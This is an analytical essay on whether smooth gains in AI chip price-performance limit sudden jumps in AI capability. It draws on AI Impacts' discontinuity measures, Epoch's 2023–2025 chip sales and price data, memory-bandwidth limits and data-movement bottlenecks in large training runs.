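# Does Smooth Hardware Price-Performance Limit Sudden Jumps in AI Capability?

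## The argument from smooth hardware progress

The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown almost every year for decades, and people who forecast artificial intelligence have long used this trend as a guide to how fast AI will improve. Some go further and argue that, because modern AI systems depend on enormous amounts of computation, AI should improve steadily if computation gets cheaper steadily, and no laboratory should suddenly have a system decades ahead of its rivals' systems.

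A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s), and its *price-performance* is that speed divided by its price, usually in inflation-adjusted dollars. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs $25,000 has a price-performance of 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

Developers use computing power, or *compute*, in several ways. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train one model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. *Inference compute* runs the finished model and limits how many copies can work at once. Developers also need *experimental compute* to test research ideas. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act let developers leave exploratory experiments out of a model's training compute, even where those experiments led to better training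 techniques.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of human cognitive work to far exceeding human ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI progress. In that model, takeoff runs from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and then to clearly superhuman systems. People argue about whether sudden jumps are likely mainly because a jump during takeoff could give one company or government a decisive advantage over everyone else.

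### Measuring a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes a metric substantially above the level expected from its past trend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The size of the discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain.

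AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, gives a worked example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. Now an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, and five years have really passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

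For a metric that grows by a roughly constant percentage, as price-performance does, the same calculation works on logarithms. Suppose price-performance has been improving by 40 percent a year, and two years after the last chip a manufacturer sells one that is ten times better. A tenfold gain equals 6.8 years of progress at the earlier rate, so subtracting the two years that passed leaves a discontinuity of a little under five years. A ten-year discontinuity would require a chip 57 times better. When a trend is already fast, a change that would astonish the industry can therefore amount to a discontinuity of only a few years.

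AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress "moderate" and a longer one "large". It also calls a jump "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* excludes any data point with fewer than two earlier ones, because there is no trend for it to break.

The group also excludes metrics that start from zero. When a company builds its first scooter, for example, the number of scooters of that brand goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but trivial. The exclusion matters more for AI, since a new system may do things that no machine did before. AI Impacts answers that any important new ability would also raise some broader metric with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group concedes that it may not have examined such broad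 metrics properly.

On an older page, AI Impacts judged discontinuities of more than about ten years of progress to be rare and had verified around five. In a fuller investigation, it examined 38 technological trends and found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of them and more than a century in 15. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, produced robust jumps of more than a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that discontinuities are "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Large robust discontinuities accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend.

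These counts overstate the rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. To try to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 had undergone a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those would survive a stricter check, and so estimated roughly a 10 percent chance that a given technology ever has a large and robust discontinuity. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and suspected that he saw too many jumps. He raised the figure to 30 percent for AI, but admitted that he had no principled way of doing so.

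Price-performance seems smoother than most of the metrics in these collections. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend in the features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in all the other metrics. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though the cost data are weak. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years' progress. That is a small sample, and the image-recognition record was only two years long when AlexNet, the neural network tested as a possible jump, appeared in 2012.

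### Five premises and a conclusion

With a definition of a jump in hand, the argument from hardware can be set out in steps.

1. Price-performance rises smoothly.
2. The compute that an AI project can use follows price-performance.
3. Capability is a smooth function of compute, and sudden software advances add little.
4. Little usable hardware stands idle.
5. AI will not itself break the hardware trend during takeoff.

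Conclusion: AI capability will not jump far above its past trend.

If price-performance rises smoothly, each project's compute follows it, and capability depends smoothly on compute, then AI capability also rises smoothly. The premises about idle hardware and AI's own effect on chips rule out two exceptions. A large stock of poorly used computers would let a new system expand at once, without waiting for new chips. AI that designed much better chips could disrupt the smooth hardware trend during takeoff, when the argument needs it to hold.

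The argument depends most on its premise about capability, because that premise must account for software. A training method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations has the same effect as ten times the hardware. Researchers call the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability *algorithmic efficiency*, and they multiply it by physical compute to get *effective compute*. The argument requires that algorithmic efficiency not jump and that capability respond to effective compute without a sharp threshold. If either condition failed, capability would jump even if hardware did not change.

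The argument applies especially well if researchers already have roughly the right algorithm and need only accumulate enough chips to run it at sufficient scale. AI Impacts notes that people would traditionally expect continuous progress in that case, though some argue for a jump even then. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg framed an early version of the argument similarly, asking whether hardware or software would arrive last.

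### The compute identity

The claim that a project's compute follows price-performance is easier to test with a formula. The European Commission tells developers they can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their running time in seconds, their peak speed in FLOP/s and their *utilisation*, the share of that peak they achieve. In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

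The number of chips times the speed of each is the same quantity as the money spent on chips times their price-performance. Substituting one for the other gives an identity in dollars:

training compute = dollars spent on computing × operations per second per dollar × running time × utilisation

The dollar figure is the cost of buying the hardware. The chips outlast the training run, so a developer who rents them for a few months pays much less.

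A developer with $100 million could buy 4,000 of the $25,000 chips described at the beginning, with a combined peak of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Running them for 10 million seconds (about 116 days) at 50 percent utilisation would yield 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Since the four factors multiply, a jump in any one of them raises the total by the same proportion. The last column of the table converts each gain into years of hardware progress at the same assumed rate of 40 percent a year.

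| Change to one factor | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent years of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁵ | – |
| Price-performance up 40 percent | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Utilisation up from 50 to 75 percent | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |
| Running time doubled to 232 days | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| Spending up tenfold to $1 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 |

Utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so raising it from this starting point can at most double the total. Longer runs take more calendar time, and rivals keep improving in the meantime. Spending has no comparable limit nearby, and the price-performance trend does not constrain it. If a developer multiplied its hardware budget by 2.5 every year while price-performance rose by 40 percent, its training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper hardware would account for only about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Training compute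 can grow very unevenly even when price-performance improves smoothly, so the second premise needs separate support.

The identity also helps distinguish between kinds of jump. In the comments on Sempere's post, readers argued over GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as the largest language model of a few months before. One commenter held that when more resources push a model along a predicted curve, any discontinuity is in the investment rather than the technology. In the identity, this is a jump in dollars spent, not in price-performance. The distinction may not matter to people affected by the resulting system, but it matters for prediction, because budgets and chip designs change suddenly for different reasons.

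### The argument's appeal and its critics

A large part of the argument's appeal is that hardware is the best-measured input to AI. The European Commission asks for estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent, and it calculates several from little more than a published parameter count or a number of chip-hours. Estimates of software progress are much less precise. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 per year. Forecasters have good reason to start with hardware because it is easier to measure, but that does not mean it drives most of the gains.

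Physical production is also hard to speed up. More chips require factories, specialised tools and electricity, and money cannot provide these in a week. Eth and Davidson report that people who doubt there will be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI at an accelerating pace, do so because they expect chip research or production to hold everything else back.

In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr describes an intuition, common among people who watch the field closely, that AI progress is both rapid and remarkably regular. On this view, capabilities in different domains are at very different levels but improve at similar rates, and slower growth in compute would slow capability growth. This gives some support to a smooth link between compute and capability, but it doesn't show that cheaper hardware causes the regularity, because spending and software grew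 over the same years. joelbkr also allows for an exception that matters for takeoff, in which AI systems supply so much research labour that they more than offset a slowdown in compute.

Critics of the argument reject different premises. Some doubt that the hardware trend is as smooth as it looks, or that price-performance is the right thing to measure. Others expect a surge in spending, the dollar term in the identity. A third group thinks a software breakthrough or a capability threshold could produce a jump on existing machines, and people who worry about a *hardware overhang* believe the world already has far more computing power than current AI uses well. Still others expect AI to speed up chip design or production. The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, all five would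 hold only about a third of the time. The real odds could be better, because the premises are surely not independent and a premise can fail slightly and allow only a small jump. Refuting a premise removes a reason to expect smooth progress but doesn't show that a jump will come.

One can also accept all five premises, and agree that capability will not jump above its trend, but deny that takeoff must therefore be slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson himself forecasts that AI will go from 20 percent of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems will follow within another year, with continuous progress throughout.

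## How smooth the price-performance trend is

The argument's first premise is that price-performance rises smoothly. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch combined estimated sales and prices for 24 AI chips, including Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's, for every quarter from 2023 to 2025. It then calculated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter:

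performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of each chip × units sold)

The average weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so Nvidia's chips dominate. Epoch measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. This keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. The $25,000 chip in the opening example would score 6.4 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar if it used 16-bit numbers.

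The average rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), or a doubling time of 1.7 years.

But price-performance followed that curve in hardly any part of the period. It grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and then roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. Growth sped up because buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Until late 2024 most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200, and then it shifted to the Blackwell generation, sold mainly as the GB200 and GB300. The table combines Epoch's figures for each chip into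 quarterly averages, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price is 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Change from previous quarter | GB200 and GB300 share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | +3% | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | +6% | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | +25% | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | +24% | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | +22% | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | +16% | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | +2% | 79% |

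The GB200 itself barely changed in these five quarters. The average rose because more buyers switched to it, and because the better GB300 arrived in the second quarter of 2025. By the end of that year most of the switch was over and growth had almost stopped again.

### How many years a better chip is worth

If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, a chip that improves it J-fold represents ln J ÷ ln 1.49 years of progress. A tenfold gain equals about 5.8 years. A ten-year discontinuity requires a gain of about 54-fold, or about 120-fold if two years have passed since the previous chip.

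Blackwell fell far short of this. In the last quarter of 2024 the GB200 scored 1.72 and the H100 scored 0.90, so a buyer who switched got 1.9 times as much per dollar, or 1.6 years of progress. That overstates the discontinuity, because the H100 was already on sale at the start of 2023, when it scored 0.80. From then to the GB200's arrival, price-performance rose 2.15-fold, which is 1.9 years of progress in 1.75 years, a discontinuity of about two months.

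These results depend on the growth rate one takes as normal. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, covered 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) released between 2006 and 2021. It found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or about 33 percent growth a year. The next table applies four growth rates and does not account for elapsed time.

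| Rate taken as normal | Years of progress in a 1.9-fold gain | Years of progress in a tenfold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (early 2023 to mid-2024) | 11 | 40 | 1.8-fold |
| 33% (2006 to 2021) | 2.3 | 8.2 | 17-fold |
| 49% (2023 to 2025) | 1.6 | 5.8 | 54-fold |
| 100% (mid-2024 to end of 2025) | 0.9 | 3.3 | about 1,000-fold |

Chip makers release improvements in generations, so a fair baseline has to span at least one full cycle. The 6 percent rate covers six quarters when most of the money went to one product line, and using it as the baseline would wrongly make the GB200 look like an eleven-year jump. Similar pauses have happened before. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) noted that the most cost-effective GPU had not improved for almost a year, and that this was usual in its data.

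Even with a fair baseline, the threshold for a ten-year jump is uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval alone puts it anywhere between 22-fold and 159-fold.

### Choices that smooth or roughen the curve

Averaging across buyers makes a sudden improvement look gradual. The GB200 offered 1.9 times the price-performance of the H100 from its first quarter on sale, but the average across all spending took about three quarters to improve that much. A developer who obtained early GB200s got the whole improvement at once. The hardware argument is partly about whether one project can pull away from its rivals, and for that question the sudden improvement matters more than the average trend. Epoch also counts chips when manufacturers sell them, not when they start running in a data centre. The chips running at any time include many older ones, so their average would be smoother still.

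Peak performance figures come from the manufacturer's specification sheet and depend on the kind of arithmetic counted. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, though modern training usually relies on shorter ones that chips process faster. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined 102 GPU models released since 2007. Performance per dollar grew by 41 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31 percent for 32-bit arithmetic, before adjusting for inflation. Including a feature that lets chips skip some of the zeros in their data raises these rates to 50 and 40 percent.

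A new chip design can also produce a large step in one kind of arithmetic. Nvidia added hardware support for 16-bit numbers to its data-centre GPUs in 2016, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which are circuits specialised for the matrix multiplication used in AI. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the two changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. At 41 percent a year, a tenfold gain at constant prices would equal 6.7 years of progress. Subtracting a year for the time between the two changes leaves less than six years, and the higher prices of the newer chips reduce the gain further.

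Multiplying operations by bits doesn't remove every such effect. A chip usually runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, which leaves its score unchanged. But Nvidia's B300, the GPU generation used in the GB300, runs about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its score is about 1.6 times as high when it is rated on 4-bit work. A developer who trains in 8-bit numbers gets none of that gain. This may explain much of the GB300's lead of about a third over the GB200 in Epoch's figures.

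Peak figures can also miss improvements, since actual speed depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak performance could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work.

Prices are harder to establish than performance. Nvidia publishes no official price for most of its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price more of a theoretical notion than a published number, and they had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar calculations. Epoch assigns most chips a single price for the whole period, which hides later discounts and price rises. The H100 is an exception, with an assumed price of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000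 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Its performance per dollar therefore rises by 7 to 8 percent each January, though real prices probably changed less regularly.

The choice of price matters most for Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip that Google has used mainly in its own data centres. It scored 5.88 at the end of 2025, two and a half times the GB300's score. When it appeared in the third quarter of 2024, its score was 6.3 times the H100's, which would be 4.6 years of progress. But Google did not sell the chip directly, so Epoch used what Google paid its manufacturing partners, whereas the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit.

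Google's apparent lead could come entirely from the difference in how Epoch counts prices. The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, at 75 percent. If that company-wide figure held for the GB300, valuing the chip at production cost would multiply its score by four, to about 9, and put it ahead of the v6e. This rough adjustment is unfair to Google, whose costs include its partners' profit. Google does get cheaper computing than a company that buys from Nvidia, but that is mostly a cost advantage and need not reflect a better chip.

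### Grace's check in 2017

People who tested the premise a decade ago found much slower growth in price-performance. AI Impacts reports that it improved tenfold every eight years over 75 years, and every four years over the most recent 25. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but more slowly from the mid-2010s.

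Grace (2017) examined whether the four-year pace still held, and described the available price and performance data as "a real mess". She relied on the two best sources she could find, which were Wikipedia's figures for peak GPU performance and a collection of benchmark results from the testing company Passmark. Both suggested that a tenfold improvement now took about 12 years, or roughly 21 percent growth a year. The full investigation gave a range of 10 to 16 years and found no sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017. The researchers warned that they had looked for errors whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably made the results look plausible.

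Later work with more data made the slowdown look milder. Price-performance for the 470 GPUs in Epoch's earlier study improved tenfold in about eight years. Previous estimates listed in the study range from 5 to 14.7 years for a tenfold improvement, or growth of 58 to 17 percent a year. Some of the spread comes from the type of arithmetic. One estimate from 2019 gives 14.7 years for 32-bit numbers and 6.1 years for a specialised 16-bit operation, though Epoch distrusts the faster figure because it thinks the analysis used too few data points. Epoch found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit progress in its own data.

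Grace also noted that charts of computing costs often cover ten or fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so they look regular even if individual points are badly wrong. A roughly threefold difference, or half an order of magnitude, can be indistinguishable from noise. At 49 percent a year, that is nearly three years of progress. A straight line on a chart that covers several decades is therefore good evidence against a jump equal to a century of progress, but poor evidence against one equal to two or three years.

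### Prices since the end of 2025

Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives growth of 49 percent a year since 2023. Prices have risen since the series ended. The Straits Times reports that servers containing Nvidia's AI chips will in many cases cost over 15 percent more from early 2027 because memory chips have become more expensive. If the hardware stayed the same, a 15 percent price rise would undo about four months of price-performance growth at the 49 percent rate.

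Some price increases have been much larger. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 went from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 in 2026. This cut its performance per dollar by 46 percent, which reversed 1.6 years of progress, a change about as large as the improvement from the H100 to the GB200. However, this is one workstation card, and large AI developers mostly buy other products under long contracts.

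Rental prices swing even more. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* cites the software company Cast AI's finding that renting an H100 cost 88 percent less in September 2025 than in January 2024. That would mean about eight times as much computing per rental dollar in 20 months, though the figure comes from a vendor and may describe an unusually cheap offer. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents then rose in 2026, by 35 percent for the H100 and 120 percent for the B200, a Blackwell chip. For someone renting a B200, the increase reversed about two years of progress.

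A sudden fall in the price of renting chips could abruptly increase how much computing a single project can afford. But lower rents don't create any chips, and rival projects would see the same prices. A better chip design, by contrast, increases how much computing the industry can produce for the same money.

Better designs have so far arrived in fairly small steps. Epoch calculates that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. That gain took nine years of new chips and is still smaller than the 54-fold gain that a ten-year discontinuity would need in a single step. It also averages 49 percent a year.

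This evidence suggests that a new generation of chips will bring a step worth a year or two of progress, or perhaps five or six after an unusual redesign. Growth in a given year could range from almost nothing to a doubling. The first premise holds if "smooth" allows for steps of that size, though sales records can't rule out a radically different kind of chip.

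## Which hardware measure limits AI

The growth rates in the previous section describe *peak* arithmetic, which is how many operations a chip could perform if its data always arrived in time. In practice, data often arrives late and the processors sit idle. If data movement limits AI more than arithmetic does, the first premise should be about the price of moving data.

Five properties of the hardware matter most:

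| Property | What it is | In training | In running a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic rate | Operations per second when data is always ready | Sets the pace when chips process large batches of text | Sets the pace of reading a long prompt |
| Memory capacity | Bytes a chip can hold close to its processors | Determines how many chips must share a model | Limits the model's size and the number of conversations in progress |
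| Memory bandwidth | Bytes per second between memory and processors | Matters when developers split the work into small pieces | Usually sets the pace of writing text |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Bytes per second between chips | Limits how fast chips can combine their results | Limits how well several chips can share a large model |
| Interconnect latency | Delay before even a short message arrives | Sets a minimum time for each batch | Sets a minimum time for each new piece of text |

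The memory is usually *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which Epoch AI describes as stacks of memory placed next to the processor inside the same package. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that uses HBM, reached its first customers in 2026. According to the research firm AIMultiple, the rack has 20.7 terabytes of this memory, performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 4-bit numbers and can move 260 terabytes a second between its GPUs. It can therefore do almost 14,000 operations in the time it takes to move one byte between GPUs.

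Researchers have proposed measures that count communication as well as arithmetic. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes one, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which reflects how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data. AI Impacts has estimated the cost of TEPS, but its later work on price-performance counted arithmetic operations.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

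AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The basic step is a *multiply-accumulate*: the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two FLOP. The *arithmetic intensity* of a task is the number of these steps the chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A *roofline model* uses it to set an upper limit on speed:

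highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, the limit rises with intensity until it reaches the peak arithmetic rate, then stays flat. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends the method for checking how well a chip suits a given job.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). Dividing the first number by the second gives about 299 multiply-accumulates per byte. Memory bandwidth limits workloads that do fewer than this for each byte moved to or from memory, and arithmetic speed limits those that do more. The H100 dates from 2022, but the same calculation works for its successors.

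Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, just fits into the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To write one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes and perform about one multiply-accumulate with each parameter. Reading takes 21 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. The user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, and the processors are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would double the speed for this user, while doubling its arithmetic rate would barely change it.

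Training is different because the chip processes many tokens together and reuses each parameter for all of them. If M tokens pass through a K × N matrix of parameters, the chip performs M × K × N multiply-accumulates. With one byte per number, and each number read or written once, it moves MK + KN + MN bytes. Dividing the steps by the bytes gives

arithmetic intensity = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/K + 1/N)

The next table applies this to an H100 and a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 parameters.

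| Tokens processed together | Multiply-accumulates per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 11% |
| 256 | 244 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 100% |

Generating text for one user corresponds to the first row, and training in large batches corresponds to the last row. Companies that run models avoid the first case by serving many users together, so the chip reads each parameter once for all of them.

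This works less well when conversations are long. For each conversation, the chip stores a *key-value cache* of intermediate results for the text so far, which it reads whenever it generates a new token. If the cache takes 50 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 262,000 tokens needs 13 gigabytes, more than the H100 has left after loading the 70-gigabyte model. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that long conversations force operators to move parts of these caches into slower memory or storage.

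Even a chip with more memory would have trouble reaching its peak arithmetic speed. Each extra user in this example adds 13 gigabytes of data to read but only 70 billion multiply-accumulates on the model's parameters, or about five per byte. Arithmetic on the cache raises that ratio by an amount that depends on the model's design, but in many models the ratio stays far below 299.

The cost of running a model on a given chip depends on how fast the model must generate text. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how the cost per token rises with speed, accounting for arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. A trend in price-performance for running models therefore depends on which speed one holds fixed.

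### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed has improved faster than data movement for decades, and engineers call the resulting bottleneck the *memory wall*. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), by Amir Gholami and colleagues, found that over 20 years peak arithmetic rates rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. These gains equal about 73, 26 and 19 percent a year. Latency has been even harder to improve than bandwidth.

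Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a smaller difference between arithmetic and memory growth. Arithmetic performance doubled about every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), peak 16-bit arithmetic rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold between Nvidia's A100 (2020) and B200 (2024). The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth grew about 38 percent a year in Gholami's data and about 15 percent a year in the other two comparisons. The gap may be widening more slowly than before, but the studies cover different chips and number formats.

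These figures are per chip, and newer chips cost more. In Epoch's price data, the Blackwell GPU in the GB200 provides about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an A100. If arithmetic per chip rose sevenfold and memory bandwidth fourfold, bandwidth per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold. That is roughly 11 percent a year over four years, compared with the 49 percent that Epoch found for arithmetic.

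Memory's share of four companies' spending on AI chip components also rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. It attributes the increase to AI chips' demand for bandwidth.

Designers can get much more bandwidth per chip if they accept less memory capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes a chip by the company Groq that uses no HBM. It stores data in hundreds of megabytes of very fast on-chip memory and reads it at roughly 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the H100's rate. This looks like a large jump in bandwidth per chip, but if each chip holds 500 megabytes, the 70-gigabyte model above needs 140 of them, and interconnects become more important. Cerebras builds a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of such memory and petabytes per second of bandwidth.

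Customers may be able to use different hardware designs for different tasks. Reading a prompt uses a lot of arithmetic because the model can process its tokens together, whereas writing the answer mostly uses bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes a widespread belief that running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) will require more specialised hardware, and cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example. Nvidia also licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and added a Groq chip to the Vera Rubin platform.

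### Data movement in very large training runs

Training in large batches keeps one chip busy, but a leading developer has to divide the work among tens of thousands of chips, which it can do in four ways. *Data parallelism* trains copies of the model on different text, each on its own group of chips, and combines their corrections after each batch. *Tensor parallelism* splits individual matrices across chips. *Pipeline parallelism* puts different layers of the model on different chips, which pass results along. *Expert parallelism* puts alternative parts of a layer on different chips, and only some of those parts process any given token.

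All four methods require chips to exchange data. A pipeline also leaves chips idle at the start of each batch, while the first results travel through it, and at the end, while the last ones finish. For a simple pipeline with P stages and a batch cut into m pieces, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the share of time that chips are idle as (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m). With 8 stages and 8 pieces, this is 47 percent. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces it to 18 percent, but smaller pieces have a lower arithmetic intensity, so memory bandwidth can become the limit instead. Newer schedules largely remove the idle time but use more memory.

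Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far developers could scale a three-month training run with H100-era technology. Utilisation begins to fall significantly at about 10²⁸ FLOP. At 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit precision, a run of that size would take about 1.3 million H100s. Specialised fast connections between servers could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, latency makes the run impossible however many chips the developer buys.

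This last limit exists because a model's layers process data in sequence, and each batch must update the parameters before the next one starts. Suppose a model has 200 layers and communication delays each of them by 10 microseconds on the way forward and again on the way back. A batch then takes at least 4 milliseconds, so at most about two billion batches fit into three months. To train on more text in that time, a developer has to use larger batches.

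Larger batches help less and less. A batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and once the estimate is precise, more text adds little. The paper uses this approximation:

improvement per batch = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

When the batch size equals the noise scale, each training step achieves half the greatest possible improvement. Doubling the batch size raises this to two thirds, so twice the arithmetic yields only a third more improvement per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that the useful batch size grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute, though they also cite a competing estimate. At the sixth-root rate, a training run with a thousand times the compute could use batches only about three times as large.

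The limits are probably somewhat optimistic for the hardware they describe. The model covers only the main matrix multiplications, assumes near-perfect use of the chips' fast memory, and divides work evenly between chips. However, the hardware has improved since 2024. Nvidia's fastest links connected 8 GPUs in the A100 servers the paper mentions and now connect 72 in a Vera Rubin rack, which should raise the first limit. The paper estimates that better interconnects could allow training runs up to about 100 times larger. Even larger runs would require new training methods that make much larger batches useful, or models with fewer, wider layers.

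Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around the middle of 2027, unless an undisclosed run reaches it sooner. Utilisation would then decline gradually, so this bottleneck would slow the growth of useful training compute without stopping it abruptly.

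### Capacity to run agents

To measure how well chips run AI models, Epoch has replaced peak FLOP/s with the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* and then combined it with Epoch's estimates of chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

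According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs agents. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Epoch used the index to compare all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and found the 4.6-fold growth mentioned in the previous section, with a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1.

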